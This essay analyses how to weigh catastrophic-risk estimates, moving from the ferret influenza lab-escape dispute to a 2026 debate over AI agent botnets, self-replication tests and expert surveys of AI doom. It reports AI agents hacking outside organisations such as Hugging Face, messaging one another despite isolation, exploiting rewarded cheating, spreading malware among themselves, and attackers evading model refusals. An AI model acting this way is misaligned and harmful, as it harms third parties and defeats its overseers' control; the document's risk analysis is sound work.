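Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to almost every row. Zero infections in n worker-years do not show that the rate is below 1/n, because the usual upper limit is 3/n. Fouchier had also excluded bacterial infections from the count but kept the years of work on bacteria in the total. They called the tenfold and hundredfold figures arbitrary. The American infection rate already included staff who had vaccines and drugs against the agents they handled, so Fouchier had counted part of that protection twice. Based on clinical studies, they thought vaccines and drugs might reduce an infected worker's spread of the virus by a factor of five to eight, not 100.

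These objections differ greatly in weight. Using 3/n instead of 1/n changes the answer by a factor of three, which hardly matters beside 40 million. The most damaging objection was that most of Fouchier's safeguards work only if somebody notices the accident and it happens in his laboratory. A laboratory's airtight cabinets don't protect people at another laboratory that receives dangerous material from it. In 2014 the CDC, the American disease agency, had reported three incidents in which staff sent such material out of containment because they believed it was harmless or uncontaminated.

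One study that Rozell cites estimated a 5% to 15% chance that an escape would go unnoticed. Suppose the chance is 10%, and that nobody quarantines or treats a worker with an unnoticed infection. If such an infection spreads 5% to 60% of the time, the overall chance of spread is at least 0.5% to 6%, even if no infection spreads in the other 90% of cases. That is about 2,000 times Fouchier's figure. An unnoticed infection defeats several of the safeguards in his table at once, so those safeguards do not fail independently.

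Fouchier also appealed to experience, citing a decade of flu transmission studies with no recorded infections and more than a century of flu research with no recorded release. By his later account, only about half a dozen laboratories did the transmission studies. Six laboratories working for ten years provide 60 laboratory-years, and having no infections in that time is consistent with a risk of up to 5% per laboratory per year. The record therefore could not rule out the 0.2% he was disputing, and it would have to be 50,000 times longer to directly support a rate of one infection in a million laboratory-years. The century-long record is also uncertain, because a flu strain from the 1950s reappeared almost unchanged in 1977, and some scientists blame a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier replied that nobody knows what happened and that laboratories then had limited containment. Both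 points are reasonable, but while the cause is unknown, the record cannot be treated as free of releases.

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape* (2015), the arms-control scientist Lynn Klotz calculated the risk for the whole field instead of one laboratory. If 30 laboratories did the work for ten years, the chance of at least one infection escaping was 45% at the American rate of 0.2%, and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate of one in a million. Even at Fouchier's rate, the average toll would be 4,200 deaths if one escape in ten started a pandemic that killed 140 million people. Klotz also pointed out that a rate of once in a million years still means a 63% chance of an infection within the first million years.

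Fouchier answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015) that 30 laboratories was far too many and that Klotz had ignored the safeguards. (With six laboratories, the American rate gives a risk of about 11% over ten years.) He also dismissed the CDC incidents because nobody had been infected, though a reactor analyst would have counted them as precursors. But he conceded that his tenfold reduction was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from stealing a virus and releasing it.

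The argument-error formula brings the estimates closer together. Suppose we are 99% sure that Fouchier's safeguards work as he described, and allow a 1% chance that his laboratory is no safer than the average in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation. The risk is then between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year, almost all of it from the 1% chance that he is wrong. He would have persuaded us to lower their estimate by a factor of 100, but the remaining factor of 400,000 in his calculation would have no effect. Using Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures for deaths, the average number of deaths from a single laboratory would still be between about 20 and 16,000 a year.

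Rozell thought another calculation was unlikely to bring the two camps to agreement, because they disagreed about what counts as evidence. Fouchier wanted data on viruses like his, in laboratories like his. His critics thought that people everywhere make similar mistakes, and wanted data on human error in general. This is the reference class problem again, since Fouchier's class fits his laboratory better but contains almost no data, while the critics' class has data but fits less well. Rozell suggested that researchers look for ways to answer the same scientific questions with less dangerous viruses, which Kawaoka had agreed was possible for some of the work. People who disagree about the odds of an escape can still prefer a virus that could not cause a pandemic.

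American policy has moved back and forth without any agreement on the number. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* records that the government lifted its funding pause in December 2017, when it had a new system for reviewing proposals. In July 2026 the government issued the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which declares that the possible benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks and that nobody should do it anywhere. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives a microbe harmful new abilities. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November. In *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease specialists told Infection Control Today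 that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for the next natural outbreak.

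## What does practitioners' experience say about AI catastrophe?

Fouchier and his critics argued about laboratories that already existed, but in the autumn of 2026, people who defend computer networks had to judge a warning about AI systems that nobody had built yet.

### From September to December

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely. Amodei thought this botnet might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

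Amodei was reacting to incidents that summer in which AI agents being tested at several companies broke into the real computer systems of outside organisations, as Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* recounts. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack did little damage, which Amodei conceded made it "easy to dismiss", in passages quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. But he argued that a more capable swarm equally at odds with its makers' wishes could have caused a catastrophe. He believed that an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

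Security practitioners began to object within days. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected several of their replies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of running AI models. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any number of such plots if they never have to show how one would happen. Derek Banks of Black Hills Information Security told SC Media that agents with their own message boards and agendas made a good headline but weren't what his teams saw in their work for clients.

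Other security practitioners were worried. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, thought that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Dana Simberkoff, who is responsible for security at AvePoint, found it "hard to overstate how serious this is". Because practitioners disagreed, they offered no single verdict to set against Amodei's.

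On 12 October, Anthropic published tests in which AI models carried out parts of the process of copying themselves across a simplified network. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's projection that small models could complete the whole process by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described the work as an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports both his reaction and that of Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, who found the results worrying even though they came from controlled conditions. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought nobody yet knew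 how likely the outcome was.

The most important news since then has come from defenders. On 17 November, Google reported that an attacker was running an AI system that found and exploited weaknesses in website software with nobody directing it, which its researchers had not seen before. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* notes that Mandiant, Google's own incident-response unit, had sounded much calmer in March, when it wrote that it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. By early December nobody had reported a botnet like the one Amodei described, but that doesn't refute him, because his 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027.

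### What a lack of sightings can show

Banks's remark about real engagements is like the dam keeper's report of twenty dry years. It counts against Amodei's claim only to the extent that Banks would have seen something different if Amodei were right.

Suppose a security firm handles 300 engagements a year. Suppose also that once attackers have agents capable of running Amodei's botnet, signs of those agents turn up in one engagement in a hundred. The chance that the firm has seen no sign depends on how long attackers have had them:

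| Attackers have had such agents for | Engagements that could have shown them | Chance of seeing no sign |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1,500 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| One year | 300 | 5% |
| Three months | 75 | 47% |
| No time yet | 0 | 100% |

The firm's experience is overwhelming evidence against attackers having had these agents for years, but Amodei thought only that such agents might exist in 6 to 12 months. The chance of the firm seeing no sign of them by September was 100% whether he was right or they are never coming, so the likelihood ratio is one. Someone who gave his warning a 10% chance before hearing from the firm should still give it 10%.

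The lack of sightings counts for more if weaker agents would appear first. If attackers had been using detectable forerunners of these agents for three months, the likelihood ratio would be about 2.1 in favour of the sceptics, and the 10% probability would fall to 5%. This assumes the firm would notice the forerunners. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests, and two of the three told the company they had not detected the intrusion, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. If the firm notices only one sign in three, the ratio drops to about 1.3 and the 10% falls to 8%.

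The message boards that Banks doubted did exist. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had described how about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Banks may have been entirely right about his clients' networks, but no amount of work for clients would have revealed this exchange, because it happened during a developer's internal test.

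Experience of AI also goes out of date faster than experience of dams. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute found that in 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year of experience. In 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require a person with more than ten years of experience. A defender with a twenty-year career had therefore faced attackers with expert-level AI for two years at most. The institute also built separate tests for autonomous replication, partly because this could be especially hard to reverse. The first models it tested could not complete every step, so defenders at the time could not have encountered the whole process.

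A dispute in November 2025 shows how personal experience of a tool can mislead. Anthropic had reported that Chinese hackers were using Claude to carry out roughly 80% to 90% of the work of an attack. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, he asks why the models obey attackers 90% of the time when "the rest of us" get flattery, refusals and nonsense. His frustration was good evidence of how the models behaved for him, but weaker evidence about people who had spent months learning to get past the refusals. A year later, Google found attackers who needed no human in the loop. This doesn't confirm Anthropic's 2025 report, but it does show that the limit Tentler inferred from his own use did not last.

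### Objections about how it would work

Many of the sceptics also gave reasons why an AI botnet would fail. The soundness of these reasons doesn't depend on how many years anyone has worked, and researchers can test them.

Lee's reason was computing cost. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little once it has hijacked the devices, but an AI swarm needs a model and computers powerful enough to run it. A company that sells access to a commercial model can watch for misuse and cut the swarm off, while an attacker who uses an open model, which anyone can download, has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News that agents would need human help to get many more advanced chips. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* had already objected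 that moving a large model around a monitored network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic.

Anthropic tested this objection in October 2026 and found that many cheap devices could share the work, but so slowly that parts of the process might take days. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the models that could reliably direct the whole process were too large for cheap devices, and that no model small enough for those devices could complete it on its own. The limit Lee described therefore still held then, and its strength depended on the gap between the model size the process needed and the size cheap devices could run. Anthropic forecasts that this gap will close by the end of the year. Anyone can check the forecast by repeating the tests on newer small models.

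A second objection was that the internet is too varied for one attacker to bring down. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that it runs on millions of routers from different manufacturers with different operating systems, and that "diversity is a defense". Variety protects the internet largely because the attacker has to do extra work for each kind of device. If an expert needed two weeks for each kind, covering 500 kinds would take one person about 19 years. If an AI model could do each in an hour, it would take three weeks.

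Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, knows from long study of botnets how much the work of adapting them matters. In 2016 a botnet called Mirai, made of home routers and cameras, disrupted Amazon, PayPal and other large sites for users across the United States and parts of Europe. It ran on several kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new kind. Bailey said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that automating this work would be new, though he didn't think Anthropic had demonstrated it "in a compelling way", since the network was simulated and the break-in was trivial. He expects self-replicating models to arrive in some form and thinks they will change the economics of attack and defence without doing anything fundamentally new.

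Banks had made a similar point about novelty. He had seen no AI agent invent a class of attack that people hadn't already used, which he thought natural for models trained on published human work. He concluded that if AI could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, human attackers could exploit it now, only not at the same scale or speed. But Amodei's warning was about scale and speed. Mirai did its damage through weaknesses that were already well known, and the system that Google found in November exploited flaws that software makers had fixed but many users had not yet patched. Both sides could have predicted that finding, which supports Banks's description of the attacks but weakens the case for relying on a human somewhere in the process to slow them down.

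The dispute over takedown is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that a botnet able to run its own models would have no central point for defenders to shut off. Bailey thinks a real one would more likely install on each device a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, which would give defenders something to look for. Anthropic's proposed remedies are old. Internet providers can tell customers their devices are infected and restrict those devices' access, which worked well against Mirai, and governments can ban easily guessed default passwords, as the United Kingdom has done. If these measures work just as well against an AI botnet, the word "persistent" in Amodei's warning is wrong even if the rest is right.

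Part of the disagreement is about what taking over the internet means. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, who considered a complete takeover nearly impossible, told Sabin that it would be more useful to ask what the phrase "means operationally". Diana Kelley of Noma Security called a takeover "a huge leap" but found it credible that badly controlled agents could soon run large botnets and do substantial damage. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". An attack that shut down hospitals and payments in several countries for a week would be consistent with all three views, and Amodei would probably count it as what he had warned about.

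### Precursors or test flights?

Amodei regards the summer's incidents as early steps towards something worse. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal disagree. They say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent years examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They compare the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to find where it breaks. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. It gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, and earlier training had rewarded undetected cheating. The writers see no clear evidence that commercially released models with reasonable safeguards are dangerously misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend.

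This is a good reason not to apply the rate of incidents in tests to ordinary use. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is about one in 47,000, but the figure is hard to interpret even for tests, because a model can break into a real company only if its test environment is connected to the internet, which Anthropic had not intended. If only 1,000 of the runs had such a connection, the rate among those runs would be one in 333.

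The comparison with test flights has limits. Engineers fly prototypes over empty land or sea because they expect some to crash. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test, so this was closer to a prototype leaving the range and crashing in a town. Engineers also know how much load a wing should bear before they test it, so if it breaks, they can tell whether the design was bad or the load was beyond what the wing was designed for. Nobody had set a level of pressure below which OpenAI's agents should have stayed within their instructions, so it is difficult to say which kind of failure this was.

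People also disable safeguards outside tests. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that nobody has found a robust way to stop people from removing the safeguards on an open model. Some of the troubling behaviour may already have occurred outside tests too. In an August experiment, Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting goals, and they attacked one another with self-replicating malware. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that Anthropic designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already observed in real deployments. Outsiders would need details of those deployments to know how closely the experiment resembled them.

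A test failure can still be a precursor. Reactor analysts would take the agents' escape and cooperation as given and estimate the chance that the Hugging Face attack would have led to a lasting botnet. For that to happen, the agents would have had to find somewhere to run that OpenAI could not switch off, spread through many kinds of device, and survive the clean-up. If the chances of these steps were 1%, 10% and 20%, multiplying them would give 0.02%, which is below the 0.1% that Minarick and Kukielka used as their threshold for a significant reactor precursor. If better models raised the first figure to 50%, the same incident would score 1%, ten times the threshold.

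These percentages are invented, and nobody has the data to measure the real ones. But they show how the Breakthrough writers could be right about the models of July 2026 and Amodei could be right to worry about those of 2027. Multiplying the percentages may understate the danger, because a model that is better at finding somewhere to run will probably be better at spreading and surviving too.

### What developers and defenders can each see

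Anthropic can examine how people use Claude, and its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The report tries to estimate how much more harm each attacker did with AI than they could have done without it. A defender would struggle to make that estimate, because an intrusion seldom reveals how much of the work a model did. Developers can also test unreleased models, so they may know about a new ability months before any attacker has it.

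But a developer can see only what happens on its own service. Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, has seen attackers switch to open models after Claude's safeguards got in their way. The system that Google found in November used several models, some of them on the operator's own computers, where no developer could have monitored them. According to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, the system could carry out several stages of an attack, from studying software updates to keeping its access afterwards. Google discovered it on a server that somebody had left open to the internet. If the operator had been more careful, there might still be no publicly known case of such a system.

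Developers don't always notice or promptly disclose what their models do. Anthropic began reviewing its past tests only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Outside researchers revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged this after it became public. Franzen reports that researchers then found that the agents had used at least ten more websites without permission. The researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to an attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May, two months before the public heard about Hugging Face. Defenders who relied on the companies' announcements in June would have missed all of these incidents.

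In response to the October forecast, Canal said he would have begun to worry seriously about self-replicating models in the summer of 2027, but he allowed that Anthropic's staff might be making better predictions because they knew things about current research that he did not. That is a fair reason to move some way towards their date, but nobody outside the company can check it, and Anthropic would look just as well informed if it had no such knowledge. Amodei's essay proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, which would partly solve this problem. An evaluator who had seen the unreleased models and agreed with the forecast would add real evidence, whereas another executive's agreement adds little.

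Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic filed to go public soon after the October post, and a company that warns about the power of AI also advertises its own models. But Amodei was asking for limits that would slow his own business. Canal thinks it more likely that AI companies really fear one another's recklessness, though his own firm works for AI companies.

Most of the practitioners whom reporters quoted work for companies that sell security products, testing or training, and their advice tends to match what they sell. Dave Gerry of Bugcrowd, which organises independent attacks on its customers' software to find weaknesses, recommended independent adversarial testing. These companies could gain from playing down the threat from AI, but they could also gain from playing it up, because frightened customers buy more security. A vendor who says that familiar defences will still work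 may be protecting an existing product or passing up the chance to advertise a new one.

Since motives could bias people's claims in several directions, it is better to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Anthropic isn't the only source of evidence for AI worms. Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, reported that in June, three months before the essay, researchers built a prototype worm that learns as it spreads, hoping to help people prepare. Martin's complaint about exaggeration was fair because Anthropic's conclusions went beyond its tests, but the complaint gives no reason to doubt the test results.

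### Hands-on skill in biology

The dispute over AI and biological weapons centres on tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions don't convey, and researchers have tested part of it experimentally. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), studied how laboratories and past weapons programmes had worked. They found that scientists with written instructions, money and good equipment often could not repeat a result until they had worked beside someone who had already achieved it. Secrecy made this worse by keeping scientists apart. If they are right, a novice using an AI model that can recite every published method would still get stuck in the laboratory.

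The tacit-knowledge argument draws on experience, but it is much more useful than "we have never seen it" because it identifies the step at which a novice would fail. In March 2025, Anthropic reported in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* that its models approached or exceeded expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, though it still judged them below the threshold for substantially greater risk. In a RAND paper that June, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety assessments relied too heavily on the tacit-knowledge barrier. They pointed to people without formal training who had carried out technically demanding attacks with the help of written sources. They also found that 2024 models could write out much of the practical guidance that experts had thought impossible to write down. They could not show how much a novice would achieve with that guidance.

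Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 novices tasks modelled on steps in virus research. A randomly assigned group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

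The AI group succeeded somewhat more often than the internet group on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

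Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have expected most novices to fail even with excellent advice, and most did. But only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so it could measure AI's effect on completion only very imprecisely. The counts are only about 2.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as they are if AI doubles the chance of finishing, using the underlying success rate that best fits the counts under each hypothesis. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand should still give the doubling a chance of nearly 30%.

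The participants were also unlike the people Brent and McKelvey worry about, who might have more skill, more time or a strong motive, and might work in a team. The trial used models from mid-2025, and users may since have learned to get more from them. The result also doesn't apply to hacking, where an agent can carry out the steps itself and find out within seconds whether they worked. A trial with newer models would be more informative if it were larger. It would need about 640 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

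## How reliable are numerical estimates of AI catastrophe?

Hong and colleagues could count how many novices finished a laboratory task, but nobody can run a trial of human extinction, so people who fear it estimate the probability themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did so in September 2026 after a colleague resigned over the danger from AI. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He called the risk from existing models "low", according to MyJoyOnline. Most of his estimate therefore comes from systems nobody has built, which have no operating record.

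### What "above 10%" can mean

Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency, because nobody has observed many civilisations develop AI and counted how many died out. We can usually make such a belief precise by asking what odds someone would accept in a bet, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Suppose instead that Hubinger could remove either the danger from AI or the danger from an approaching asteroid that astronomers give a 10% chance of wiping us out. If he would remove the danger from AI, his degree of belief is above 10%.

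Waiting until 2036 will reveal little about whether a 10% estimate of the risk of human extinction by then was right. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check. If humanity survives, someone who put the risk at 10% will have given that outcome a 90% probability, and someone who thought the risk negligible will have given it nearly 100%, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects estimates from other well-known people. The highest, 99.99%, is from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". These people may not be estimating the same thing, since "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.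 Secondary sources also describe Dario Amodei's estimate differently. Scribner reports a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives his 25% as a chance of human extinction.

### What surveys and panels have found

In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question. In 2023, researchers surveyed 2,778 people who work on AI and asked 1,321 of them how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, and a journalist could truthfully report either figure as what researchers think. The mean is higher because some people gave very high answers. If the lower half averaged 2%, for example, the upper half must have averaged about 30%.

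The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Another project, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasons between rounds. Its definition of catastrophe included much smaller events.

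| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same by 2050 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities kill over a million people, cost over $100 billion or do comparable intangible harm by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

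The 21.5% estimate is about 70 times the 0.3% estimate for roughly the same deadline, but much of the gap comes from their definitions of catastrophe. The higher estimate counts a $100 billion loss, while the lower one requires about 800 million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's experts also considered the smaller disaster in the table and thought that, if it happens by 2050, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of it happening by 2050 gives about 15% by 2031, which is close to the other group's 21.5% for an event of roughly similar size.

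Small changes in a question's wording can affect estimates as much as the size of the event does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for machines that could do most jobs was about 69 years earlier than their date for the full automation of labour. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute once had to correct a report because it had presented panellists' predictions of one another's verdicts as probabilities.

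Estimates also depend on who responds. Before a public event about extinction at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a version of the 2023 question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Neither the people who attend such an event nor the researchers who choose to answer a survey about extinction are a random sample.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. The median was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. The models learned from much of the same text, which includes many people's guesses about AI doom. As with the ten dam keepers who shared shifts at one dam, their 241 answers may therefore contain little more evidence than one.

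The human panel's estimates are more useful when the experts are asked to assume a particular rate of AI progress. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1%. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the figure is 5%. An expert who accepts both figures, thinks these are the only two possibilities, and puts the overall risk at 2%, as the panel does, must give rapid progress a 25% chance. If progress then proves rapid, she should raise her estimate to 5%, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether advanced AI is dangerous. A low estimate can therefore depend partly on a forecast of slow progress, which we can check.

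### The 2022 tournament and its results so far

In 2022 the institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other dangers, and others were superforecasters. After they had exchanged arguments for months, the median specialist gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 2.13%, according to Hadshar. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki lists medians of 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters, nearly an eightfold difference.

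When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Each percentage below is the probability a group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
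| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. But all four resulted from surprisingly fast progress in language models, so the real ratio may be closer to that of a single row, which is between two and four to one.

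The specialists' advantage disappeared when the institute scored all 38 questions. The two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the specialists had also expected faster progress in climate technology and were wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Some of the specialists' success with AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, which happened to be correct for AI.

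Short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently give high or low estimates of extinction risk, so the results are no reason to prefer the specialists' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. But the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason for them to revise their estimate. If rapid progress multiplies the danger by five, as the 2026 panel thought, and the superforecasters had assumed slow progress, their 0.38% would become about 1.9%. That is still below the specialists' figure, which should also rise because the specialists underestimated progress too.

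The best forecasters may soon all be AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems now equal or beat top people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that nobody yet knows how far their skill extends to unusual ones. In September 2026 the institute began publishing AI-made forecasts of AI disasters. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), these forecasts put the probability of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford sees an advantage in also forecasting smaller losses, since we can observe those and might learn something from them about larger ones.

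How well we can estimate the chance of a huge disaster from data on small ones depends on how fast disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Going from a thousand deaths to a billion takes six tenfold steps. If each step makes a disaster ten times rarer, a billion-death disaster is a million times rarer than a thousand-death one, but if each step makes it only three times rarer, the factor is 729. Several years of data on small disasters might not be enough to distinguish these two patterns, and the small disasters may have different causes from the large one.

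### Why well-informed people disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a study that brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some not. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the other. The two groups spent weeks looking for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change one another's minds. Neither group moved far, and the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

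The two groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and included other bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics then gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might do great harm and whether that harm would amount to extinction. A minister who hears only the sceptics' figure of 0.12% could easily conclude that they think AI is safe.

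Another possible explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. Of these, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than ourselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

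Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also gave participants a short passage chosen at random, and the arguments for concern hardly changed anyone's views. This is slight evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause, though participants read for only five minutes. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

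The most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the sceptics did. Each group knew more about the subject that makes its own view seem natural, so either could use one of Field's results to dismiss the other group.

### Does building AI help people forecast its effects?

Hubinger's work gives him evidence that outsiders lack about how well current safety methods work. He wrote in the same post that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He has the expertise to make that statement, but the 10% estimate also depends on matters outside his expertise.

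Suppose extinction requires three things. Developers must build superintelligent AI within ten years, it must have aims that conflict with our survival, and it must manage to kill everyone. If the chances of these steps are 70%, 50% and 30%, the chance of extinction is 10.5%. Developers get regular feedback on the first step and some on the second, because today's models sometimes do things their makers did not want. They get none on the third. Lowering the third step's chance from 30% to 1% reduces the chance of extinction to 0.35% without changing anything an AI developer knows well.

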